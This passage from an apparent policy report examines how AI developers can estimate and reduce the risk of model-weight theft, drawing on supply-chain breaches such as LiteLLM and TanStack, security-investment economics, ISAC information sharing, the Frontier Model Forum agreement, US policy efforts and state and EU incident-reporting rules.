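No published method sets w for AI developers, so a developer has to judge it by how much it has in common with the peer. Shared suppliers are perhaps the easiest part to check. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes how an attacker slipped password-stealing software into LiteLLM, a tool that many AI developers use. The company had accidentally published a key in May and removed the file, but never cancelled the key. The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the compromised version. A developer that had installed LiteLLM should give a high weight to a breach that came through it, even if the victim was a much smaller company.

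A shared supplier can also be a cloud provider or an outside tester. The second breach that Greig reported at Fireworks came through a cloud provider, so it is more relevant to that provider's other customers than to a developer with its own buildings. In May 2026 attackers probed the public systems of METR, which tests AI models, in an attempt to reach leading models, according to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026). Reaching a model through a tester usually gives an attacker much less than a copy of its weights, but a successful attack on a tester could affect several developers at once.

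The layout of the systems matters too. The theft of a peer's weights from a research server is more relevant to a developer whose researchers can also download whole copies than to one that keeps its weights on a few locked-down machines. A theft from the machines that answer customers' questions is more relevant to the second developer.

A developer should also ask who the attackers were and what they wanted. A criminal group that steals whatever it can sell will try many companies, so its success against one developer is evidence about the risk to most of the others. A state that wants the best available model may have no interest in a developer whose models are a year behind, so developers that judge their own risk by a theft from the leader may overestimate it. The leader, in turn, can learn little from the theft of a minor model about the attackers it should fear most.

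One weight can hardly capture all of this, so banks divide the problem. The standard grid under the Basel II banking rules has eight business lines and seven types of risk, and banks model losses within the cells that apply to them. A developer could likewise keep separate estimates for thefts through suppliers, by insiders and by direct intrusion, each with its own weight, and then add up the rates. An insider theft at a peer would then raise only the insider estimate. But each estimate would rest on even less evidence.

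The bank models also adjust for size, separately from relevance. *The Quantification of Operational Risk* multiplies each bank's rate by a factor such as its number of transactions or staff. A developer could use the number of people who can reach the weights or the number of sites that hold them, so that a year at a company with more of either counts as more exposure.

However the developer chooses the weight, it should do so before it hears of a theft, when it has less reason to distance itself from the victim. Suppose the developer in the starting case counts its peers' clean years at a weight of 0.5, then decides after a theft that the victim was not very similar and counts the theft at only 0.1. Under the formula, its estimate rises from 2% to just 2.4%. If 0.1 is the right weight for those peers, it applies to their clean years too, and the estimate should be 3.9%.

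### When one campaign hits several developers

One attacker can reach several developers through software they share, but the model treats each theft as a separate event. In May 2026 a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud planted malicious code in packages from TanStack, an open-source project whose software many companies build into their own. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) reported that the malware stole a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories at OpenAI. Mistral (2026) traced its own infection to a developer's device and found that the attack had led to the publication of compromised versions of its software.

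OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) stated that the company had found no evidence of damage to its production systems or intellectual property, and Mistral found no impact on its wider infrastructure. Neither case was a theft of weights. But if such a campaign did take weights from two peers, in the starting case this would count as two thefts and put the developer's risk at 6%. Counting the campaign as one event would give 4%. The lower figure better reflects how often such campaigns happen, because the second theft adds little independent evidence.

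Developers' clean years overlap just as their breaches do, so the overlap in breaches is not a reason to relax. If all eight developers rely on one cloud provider, their 24 clean developer-years contain only three years of evidence about whether an attacker can get through that provider. By the rule of three, three clean years are compatible with a rate as high as one successful attack a year. A developer could account for both kinds of overlap by separately estimating how often such campaigns occur and what share of developers each one reaches.

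A yearly average also doesn't show when attacks happen. Attacks tend to cluster, because an attacker with a working method uses it repeatedly until defenders close the gap. The danger to other users of the same software is much higher than the yearly average in the days after a campaign begins, and drops later. Mistral's compromised packages were available for about three hours. The malicious version of LiteLLM was up for about two, and within four and a half hours of its release the attacker was trying stolen passwords on Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models they gave access to. A developer that hears of such an attack should search its systems that day, before deciding whether to change next year's budget.

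### Whether to wait for a breach before spending

An estimate of risk matters only if it can change a decision. Suppose a protection costs $1 million a year and would stop every theft. If the annual risk of theft is 2%, the protection is worth buying for an asset worth more than $50 million. If a theft from another developer raises the estimate to 4%, the threshold falls to $25 million, so the decision changes only for assets worth between $25 million and $50 million. A leading model is probably worth more than that, in which case the developer should have bought the protection even at the 2% estimate.

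That comparison assumes a choice between buying now and never buying. Security economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn of the University of Maryland argued in 2003 that a company can also wait. Security spending is hard to reverse and its benefits are uncertain, so keeping the money until the company knows more has value. Economists call this freedom to delay an investment a deferment option. Gordon repeated the argument to the US Congress in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector* (2007), where he described waiting as a partial answer to the difficulty of estimating what security is worth.

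*Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) restated the 2003 example. A security chief wants to hire consultants for the rest of the year for a nonrefundable fee of $1 million. The consultants are equally likely to save the company $40,000 or $200,000 a month by preventing breaches. After one month the company will know which.

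If it hires them at once, the expected saving is $120,000 a month, or $1.44 million over the year, which leaves $440,000 after the $1 million fee. If it waits a month, it will hire them only if the higher figure turns out to be right. There is a 50% chance of that, and it would then save $200,000 a month for eleven months, or $1.2 million after the fee, so waiting is worth $600,000. The option to wait is worth the $160,000 difference, so the finance chief turns down the request.

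Waiting a month keeps the company from spending $1 million to save $480,000, a mistake it would otherwise make half the time. The delay risks $200,000 in losses from breaches during that month. That is a low price for finding out, and the company can still prevent losses in the remaining eleven months.

Companies do seem to wait for a breach before investing heavily in security, at least judging by the four breached firms that Gordon and colleagues studied: Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase. These firms greatly increased their security spending straight after a major breach. Target, for example, announced in its next annual report that it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million in chip cards and the equipment to read them. But all four are well-known victims, so the sample leaves out firms that invested early.

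Gordon and colleagues then added information from other companies. Suppose the firm joins a sharing group whose reports identify the right savings figure 85% of the time. If it hires the consultants immediately when the reports indicate high savings, and waits the month when they indicate low savings, the expected value rises to $646,000. Shared information is better than simply waiting if it is right more than 72% of the time. Gordon and colleagues expect it to be most accurate among similar firms.

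The example changes substantially if the first breach destroys the asset. Suppose that in the high-threat case the company loses a single $2.4 million asset in the first month, instead of $200,000 in each of twelve months, so the total loss is the same. The right-hand column below is recalculated under this illustrative assumption and does not come from Gordon and colleagues.

| Strategy | Losses spread over the year | First breach destroys the asset |
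|---|---|---|
| Hire the consultants now | $440,000 | $440,000 |
| Wait a month, then decide | $600,000 | $0 |
| Act on peers' reports that are 85% accurate | $646,000 | $556,000 |

Waiting now has no value, because if the threat is high, the company finds this out only by losing the one thing it could have protected. If the threat is low, the consultants are not worth their fee. The original argument favours delay because the spending is irreversible, but with model weights the theft is irreversible, which favours acting early. "Destroys" is an exaggeration for a copied model, but the developer does permanently lose sole possession of it.

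In the second version, peers' reports add $116,000 to the value of the best strategy available without them, compared with $46,000 in the original, because the company can no longer learn safely by waiting for its own losses. That advantage disappears if the asset is worth more than about $4 million. Even a 15% chance that a reassuring report is wrong then justifies the $1 million fee, so the company should hire the consultants whatever its peers report.

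Waiting for a peer's breach can still make sense if the peer is likely to be hit first. Suppose that if the threat is high, a breach at a peer will reveal it within a month, and let q be the chance that the attackers reach the company before then. Waiting is worth $700,000 × (1 − q), which beats hiring immediately if q is below about 37%. If nine developers were equally likely to be the first victim, q would be 11%, so waiting would be better. But if the asset were worth $24 million and the fee were the same, waiting would be better only if q were below about 2.3%.

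These figures make waiting look better than it is, because they assume that the peer notices its breach, announces it promptly and describes it well enough for others to act. They also assume that protection works from the day the company pays for it. A developer that needs months to install its controls would remain exposed for those months after a warning, and it might get no warning if the attackers target a shared supplier. The calculation also leaves out harm to others. As Gordon told Congress, a firm bears the full cost of its security but receives only part of the benefit. A delay that suits the developer may therefore be a poor choice for the people a stolen model could harm.

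However, a developer does not have to delay all of its security spending. In the original example, the company had already committed $1.5 million to basic security and was delaying only the last $1 million. A developer could start now on slow measures and on those that block many routes to the weights, and hold back money for measures it can install within days. Its peers' breaches would then help it decide how to spend that money.

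## What do information-sharing bodies pass on, and does it help?

Public accounts of a breach often arrive late and omit the useful details, so companies in many industries also warn each other privately through their sector's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). ISACs work reasonably well for sharing technical traces that a computer can search for, but less well for sharing why an attack succeeded, which a developer needs to know to protect its weights from a different attacker.

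### How one report reaches another company's logs

IT-ISAC's *Membership Brochure* describes the ISAC for information technology, a non-profit founded in 2000 whose members also work together on incidents. Eight US communications companies, including AT&T and Verizon, launched a much smaller ISAC in May 2026. McCann (2026) reported in *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative* that the companies' security chiefs would form its first board.

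Suppose an analyst at one member company notices that someone has logged in to an employee's account from an unfamiliar internet address at 3 a.m. and started copying files from a research server. The analyst blocks the account and finds a program the intruder left behind. The company now has three indicators: the address, the program's file fingerprint and the name of the site that was receiving the files.

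The analyst removes the names of employees and customers and submits the indicators through the ISAC's private website. ISACs commonly let members submit anonymously, so other members see the report without learning who was attacked.

The analyst also chooses a label that tells recipients how widely they may share the report. Most ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol, which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Red limits the report to the individuals who receive it. Amber lets them share it within their organization and with its clients, but only with people who need it, and a stricter version excludes the clients. Green allows sharing within the wider security community but not in public, and clear sets no limit. The labels depend mainly on trust. A cautious choice can make a report much less useful, since the recipient of a red report could not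 give the address to the colleague who runs the company's firewall.

ISAC staff then check the report, remove any remaining clues to the victim's identity and compare it with reports from other members. They send it out as a written alert and usually also in a standard format that security software can read. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* explains that ISACs also pass news between sectors through a national council.

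At another member company, the security team loads the indicators into the software that stores its logs. The team blocks the address and the site, and searches past logs for either. If one of the company's machines contacted the same site three weeks earlier, the company has probably been breached too and can start investigating. If it tells the ISAC, the staff there will know that the attacker has more than one target.

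This last step depends on the recipient. A company that keeps its logs for two weeks would find no trace of an intruder who was last there three weeks ago. Finding nothing is also weak evidence of safety, because the same attacker may have used a different address.

Anonymity is harder to preserve among AI developers because there are so few of them. If a report mentions a particular type of chip or the size of the stolen files, other members may be able to work out which company it came from. Staff could remove those details, but other developers would use them to check whether their own systems have the same weakness.

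### What members share and what they keep back

Indicators are easy to share because they reveal little about the victim, but attackers can replace many of them with little effort. In his 2013 "Pyramid of Pain", the security analyst David Bianco ranked types of information about attackers by how much trouble it causes them when defenders can recognize each type. File fingerprints are at the bottom because changing a single character in a program gives it a new fingerprint. Addresses are only slightly harder to replace. Methods are at the top because an attacker whose method is recognized has to learn a new one.

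The attack on the LiteLLM tool shows the different kinds of information that one incident can produce. The last two columns are rough judgements.

| Kind of information | Example from LiteLLM | How long it stays useful | Why a victim might withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Fingerprint of the malicious version | Hours to weeks for blocking, longer for searching old logs | Little reason to |
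| Attack method | Hiding password-stealing code in a trusted tool | Years | It may reveal how the victim spotted the attack |
| Root cause | A key that the company had published by accident | As long as other companies make the same mistake | It is embarrassing and may help people who sue |
| Failed control | Staff removed the file but never cancelled the key | As long as other companies have the same gap | It suggests that the victim could have prevented the attack |

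A developer that receives only the fingerprint can find out whether it installed the malicious version of LiteLLM. If it also knows about the key, it can check whether its own staff cancel keys after exposing them, which would help against attacks that don't involve LiteLLM too.

ISACs pass on more than indicators. IT-ISAC says its members share attackers' methods and that it has forums dedicated to AI-related threats. ISACs are less likely to learn the root cause of a breach or which controls failed, partly because investigators may need months to establish these, and by then lawyers may be in charge of the findings. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers for breached companies often discourage investigators from writing a full report, because opponents could use it in court.

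### Whether sharing replaces security spending

Economists disagree about how sharing affects what companies spend on their own security. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn modeled this in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, each company spends less when it shares information, because it benefits from what its partner has learned by spending on security. A company can then reach the same level of protection for less money. But each company would prefer to receive information without giving any.

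Suppose two similar companies would each expect to lose $16 million a year from breaches if they spent nothing on security. Protection worth E million dollars reduces the expected loss to 16/(1 + E) million dollars. A company on its own does best to spend $3 million, because any further dollar would save it less than a dollar. Its expected loss is then $4 million.

If the companies share what they learn, half of what each spends also protects the other, so each can spend $2 million and have $3 million worth of protection. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

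| Arrangement | A spends | B spends | A's spending plus expected loss | B's spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $3 million | $3 million | $7 million | $7 million |
| Both share | $2 million | $2 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Only B shares | $1.5 million | $3 million | $5.5 million | $7 million |

If A stops sharing, B has to spend $3 million again, and A benefits from half of that. A saves another $500,000, while B is no better off than if it had never joined. B then has no reason to keep sharing, and if it stops, both companies are back at $7 million. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn concluded that members of sharing groups need some incentive to contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange intelligence, requires each member to supply a minimum amount.

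Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more optimistic conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, companies compete on price and better security attracts customers. A company that shares more information then has reason to spend more on security, and vice versa. They found that sharing is worth more where products are close substitutes, and that larger companies benefit more. Both conditions seem to fit the leading AI developers.

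The two models may describe different kinds of spending. A developer that receives good reports about attackers could reasonably spend less on its own research into them. But it can use the reports only if it has searchable logs and people to search them, so membership makes spending on logs and staff more worthwhile. Neither paper measured what real companies did.

### What the measurements show

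The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes machine-readable indicators between federal agencies and companies. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reported that the number of indicators shared through the service had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation had dropped to its lowest level since 2017.

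Much of the fall happened because one federal agency stopped contributing, as it was concerned about the security of transferring data from its own system. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The service had apparently relied on a few large suppliers while most participants mainly received information, roughly as Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn would have predicted.

The number of indicators fell by 93%, but the service's usefulness may have fallen by less. The inspector general's earlier audit, in 2020, found that many indicators came with too little context for recipients to act on, so losing millions of those might have made little difference.

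Companies can also buy indicators from commercial vendors. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared two leading vendors with each other and with four large free feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators matched on average. When both vendors had the same indicator, one had it about a month before the other on average.

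Such a small overlap suggests that each vendor sees only a small part of what attackers do. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. They multiply the sizes of the two catches and divide by the number of marked fish in the second. By the same method, if two vendors each have 1,000 indicators for a group and 30 match, the group has an estimated 33,000 indicators in total. Each vendor then has about 3% of them, and a customer who pays for both has about 6%.

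This calculation assumes that the vendors collect independently. If they watch different regions or industries, they will overlap less and the true total will be lower than 33,000. Even so, companies have good reason to share what they know, because another member's reports will mostly be new to them. The result also means that a developer should not be very reassured by finding no matches.

The month's delay is a serious problem for blocking attacks. In the LiteLLM case, an indicator that arrived a month later could not have stopped anyone from installing the malicious version, but it could still have helped affected developers discover the compromise.

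Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who use paid intelligence. They mostly wanted to save their analysts' time, and poor coverage bothered them less than one might expect. A short list of relevant warnings saves more time than a long list of addresses. ISACs also need to share information that their members find useful. Health-ISAC's president, Denise Anderson, said in its *ISACs confront AI's promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing* that "people have to see the value in the information that's being shared". Her organization was considering whether AI could speed up its alerts.

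None of this shows whether members of sharing bodies suffer fewer thefts. A simple comparison with non-members would be misleading, because companies that join probably took security more seriously before joining.

### A bank theft that other banks did not hear about

In January 2015 thieves stole about $12 million from Banco del Austro, a bank in Ecuador. They used a stolen login to send payment orders over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Wells Fargo, the US bank that held the money, carried out the orders, which looked genuine.

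Neither bank reported the theft to SWIFT, which learned of it only in 2016. By then Banco del Austro was suing Wells Fargo, arguing that the unusual timing and size of the payments should have made Wells Fargo suspicious. Wells Fargo blamed Banco del Austro's security. The dispute may help explain why neither bank told SWIFT, since a bank that describes how thieves got in gives its opponent an argument.

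In February 2016, thieves used the same basic method on a much larger scale against Bangladesh's central bank. They sent orders to transfer almost $1 billion from the bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and got away with $81 million. After the earlier theft became public, SWIFT reminded its customers that they had to report such frauds so that it could warn others. It later introduced compulsory security controls for banks on its network.

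A warning in early 2015 would have given other banks about a year to prepare. The useful part would have been the method, in which someone with access to a bank's SWIFT terminal sends orders that other banks carry out. Any bank that knew this could have restricted access to its terminals and confirmed unusual payments by another route. Indicators from Ecuador might not have helped, because the thieves could have used different addresses and programs in Bangladesh.

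However, Bangladesh Bank might not have acted on a warning. A police investigator told Reuters in 2016 that the bank had no firewall and used cheap second-hand equipment to connect its computers to SWIFT. The New York Fed and other large banks were better placed to respond and could have treated unusual orders with more suspicion. Silence about the first theft therefore removed a chance to prevent the second, but the case doesn't show that a warning would have prevented it.

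### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, runs the main information-sharing arrangement among leading AI developers. In March 2025, all its member companies signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced models. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

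Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share information about possible attackers, their routes in and indicators.
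- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

An intrusion into the servers that store a model's weights seems to fall under threats, because anyone who copies the weights has gained unauthorized access to the model. But none of the Forum's published descriptions mention weight storage, and they describe the agreement as covering matters "unique to frontier AI", which many intrusions are not. A member could argue, for example, that a theft using a stolen employee password was an ordinary break-in. The agreement is also voluntary, so members can keep quiet even about intrusions they consider covered.

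A member could also share an indicator without explaining where it came from. The other five would then know which address to block but might not learn that anyone had come close to a peer's weights. In the previous section's model, only the known theft would change their estimate of the risk.

The Forum has since said little about how members use the agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear". The Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reported that members had shared information in the agreed categories. It mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and said that these had helped members improve their security. It did not say how many reports members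 had shared, describe any incident or name any protection that a member had changed as a result.

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief on how information about AI risks should flow between organizations. In its slides for a workshop two days later, which NIST published under the same title (2026), the Forum separates voluntary sharing among companies from formal reports to an authority and states that it plays no part in compulsory reporting. It also warns against designing a sharing scheme that accidentally triggers a legal duty to report, presumably because companies would then tell each other less.

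Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the agreement has protected anyone's weights. The Forum's public statements could be the same whether one member found an intruder near its weights in 2025 and warned the other five that day, or no member has ever reported an intrusion. An inspector was able to count what passed through Automated Indicator Sharing and show that it was shrinking, but nobody outside the Forum has comparable figures.

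Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker. The Forum could still publish the number of reports in each category, the usual delay between discovering a threat and warning other members, and how often a warning led a member to find the same attacker. These figures would not identify a victim unless the numbers were very small. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* noted that in 2026 AI companies often disclosed incidents involving their own AI agents weeks or months after they happened, but public disclosure is a poor guide to what happens privately.

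Membership is another limit. Hugging Face and Fireworks AI suffered intrusions in 2026 that other AI companies could learn from, and neither belongs to the Forum. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. That might include companies such as xAI or Mistral, but it is not clear that it would include companies that host other developers' models.

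### The US government's plans

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to share news of AI-related security threats across critical infrastructure such as power, banking and water. The plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

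The centre does not appear to have opened. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" that was still circulating within the government, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He knew of no completion date. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, or designing the centre so poorly that the industry would later set up a rival group.

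The agencies responsible have since had other difficulties. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported on 2 November that CISA was missing from public discussions of the administration's new task force. Experts told Geller that CISA's absence could make it harder for the task force to work with the companies that run essential services. Later that month, the White House replaced the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, with Kirsten Davies. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* (Hindustan Times) reported that the nominee to lead CISA was facing obstacles in the Senate.

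Existing bodies have questioned whether the government needs a new centre. IT-ISAC argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing. It says the government could send any intelligence about AI threats through existing ISACs. Meserole likewise asked Congress to strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's own, before building new ones. Both organizations would face competition from a new centre, but their argument has some merit for ordinary attacks. It is weaker for weight theft, because many of IT-ISAC's members have no weights to protect and the Forum excludes most AI companies.

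A private organization run by the International Association of Certified ISAOs, based at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, also uses the name AI-ISAC. (An ISAO is a sharing group that need not serve a single sector.) The organization first announced a launch in December 2023, well before the government's plan, and said that membership was open to companies, public agencies and universities. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced another launch in October of that year. Neither announcement presents it as the centre that the administration ordered, so a developer that reads about the "AI-ISAC" should check which one the author means.

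The government has made more progress on two other projects, although neither was designed to share news of intrusions at AI developers. One is ANCHOR-CI, a set of advisory councils through which CISA consults the owners of essential services. It builds on a 2006 arrangement and will run for two years unless the Secretary of Homeland Security extends it, according to Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. Members can also exchange information about threats. Andersen said in February that the new framework would also allow working groups on particular topics and include companies that had no clear place in the old one. An AI developer might benefit from such a group, but ANCHOR-CI has no stated role in protecting model weights.

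The other project began in July 2026, when the White House announced that it would bring AI developers and essential-service companies together to deal with software flaws discovered by AI. *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Insurance Journal, 2026) called it a coordination group, but it appears to be the same project as Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse described in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). Officials wanted to stop companies from duplicating each other's searches and to decide which flaws to fix first. They did not name the companies taking part.

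Gold Eagle was operating by August. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes software that receives reports of flaws, checks them, removes duplicates and passes suitable ones to CISA's existing disclosure system. Companies take part voluntarily, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises them to consider how the programme will handle liability and confidentiality.

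Gold Eagle could protect weights indirectly. If someone found a flaw in software that several developers use to run their models, the clearinghouse could help the developers fix it before an attacker used it. But if a bribed employee nearly stole a developer's weights, the developer would have no software flaw to report.

### Antitrust, liability and a law that keeps expiring

Competing companies have legal reasons to be careful about what they share. Antitrust law forbids rivals to coordinate on matters such as prices, and regular private meetings between the leading AI developers could attract suspicion. A company may also worry that customers, shareholders or regulators will use what it shares against it.

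Sharing only security information probably carries little antitrust risk. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law, because the information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. AI developers may also want to share what their unreleased models can do, which would reveal something about their future products.

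The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from antitrust claims and other lawsuits when they share threat indicators with each other or the government in the way the law prescribes. CNA noted that it also protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. It does not protect a company from lawsuits over the breach itself. A developer can therefore warn its peers about an attacker's address with little legal risk, but an honest account of its own mistakes could still help someone suing it.

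The Act defines an indicator more broadly than security teams usually do. The definition includes software flaws and methods of getting past a security control, so it would probably cover an account of how an intruder reached a developer's weights. A warning that a new model could help design a biological weapon would probably fall outside it. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add terms such as distillation attacks. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what developers may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies volunteered to the government.

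Congress passed the Act with a ten-year term, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that the Act lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026. Temporary funding laws have extended it since then, and the latest extension runs until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

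Most members of Congress who have dealt with the Act seem to support a long extension. But Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked one because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January, which would end Paul's chairmanship.

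Industry groups have warned that another lapse would do serious damage, and several told House leaders in a letter that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections. But Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the original law expired. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more.

That could matter a lot for AI developers, since their sharing arrangements are new and the government's centre does not yet exist. A bank that has belonged to an ISAC for twenty years already has procedures, contacts and lawyers used to the risk, whereas a developer would be deciding for the first time whether to tell its rivals about an intruder, under a law that might expire within weeks.

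## How is an account of someone else's breach turned into better protection?

Information-sharing bodies seldom explain why an attack worked, so a developer needs a fuller account of the breach to find out. Such accounts are scarce because victims have legal reasons not to write them, and the law seldom requires AI developers to report intrusions. When a good account appears, the developer has to work out what it means for its own systems, make changes and check that they work.

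### What a useful account contains

Many breach announcements say little more than that someone used stolen login details to reach a limited number of systems. Another company can do almost nothing with that. A useful account covers five things:

- How the attacker got in and moved around. A developer can then look for the same openings in its own systems.
- Which controls failed. "A stolen password" is less helpful than knowing that the account belonged to someone who had left a year earlier, and that it needed no second login check.
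- Who noticed, and how. If a customer found the intruder, the victim's own monitoring failed, and a developer with similar monitoring should expect to miss the same attack.
- What the attacker took. This helps readers judge what the attacker wanted and whether the protections around the most valuable assets held.
- What remains unknown. Readers who don't know this may fix one suspected cause and consider the matter closed.

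### Why victims write so little down

The US standards agency NIST advises companies to ask after every incident what would prevent a similar one, and to share the answers. In *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues investigated why this seldom happens. They interviewed 69 people: 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people in insurance and 5 others, including regulators and leaders of information-sharing bodies. They also presented early findings about insurance at an online workshop, where practitioners' objections led them to drop one of their twelve claims.

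A US company with cyber insurance usually reports a breach to its insurer's hotline, which a law firm typically runs. The law firm recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list and often hires them itself to keep their findings confidential. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, but material that helps a lawyer advise a client or prepare for trial can be exempt. If the investigators work for the lawyer, the company has a better chance of keeping their findings out of court.

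Courts do not always accept this arrangement, and lawyers have responded by asking for fewer reports. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases produced a written report before a court ruling about a breach at the bank Capital One, and fewer than 25% did afterward. An investigator said clients' lawyers requested a formal report in under 5% of cases. One of the largest US cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. The lawyer's and investigator's figures are individual estimates, but they agree with what most other interviewees described.

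Lawyers also influence the reports that investigators do write. One investigator described a long argument over whether a report could state that a server was vulnerable. Most lawyers wanted recommendations given orally or in slides, because a written list of missing protections could help someone prove that the victim had been negligent. Lawyers can be similarly cautious about security tests done before any breach. After one penetration test went badly, a lawyer told the testers to leave their report as a draft.

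Interviewees disagreed about how much harm the lack of written reports does. Most lawyers thought companies were as likely to follow spoken advice as written advice, though a sizable minority did not. Investigators said a written report helps security staff get funding for repairs and keep track of them. Woods and colleagues did not measure whether companies became less secure, and they warned that interviewees had an interest in defending their own professions. Their evidence that reports are missing is stronger, because lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators all described the same habit.

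Lawyers generally preferred to answer outsiders' questions orally, so a developer that wants to learn from a supplier's breach may do better to phone with specific questions than to ask for a report. A few law firms that have handled many breaches also hold much of the knowledge. Four firms, or 6% of those that Woods and colleagues identified, held 38% of the relationships with insurers.

### What AI developers have to report

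Governments could overcome this reluctance by requiring victims to report. California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, and the EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Only the EU code clearly covers a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
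|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer report stolen weights? | Only if the theft results in death or bodily injury | Only if the theft results in death or bodily injury | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives the report? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
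| How soon? | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing or reasonably believing that an incident occurred | Within 5 days of becoming aware |
| Do other developers see it? | No, only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027 | No, only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2028 | The code does not require anyone to pass it on |

The Californian law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts unauthorized access to weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a developer discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model, it would have no duty under that definition to report the theft unless the theft had already injured someone. That duty may never arise, because a thief who runs the model privately can hide what the model has helped to do. The law's separate category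 for catastrophic harm also applies only after harm has occurred.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered events showing an increased risk of critical harm, including the compromise or release of weights, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. A theft could have met that test before anyone was hurt. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the test with California's injury condition. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers less time to report than California does, but the shorter deadline doesn't apply to thefts that cause no injury.

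Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a reportable incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both also exempt the reports from public-records laws. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government, but their yearly summaries must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's security, which may include most of the details another developer could use.

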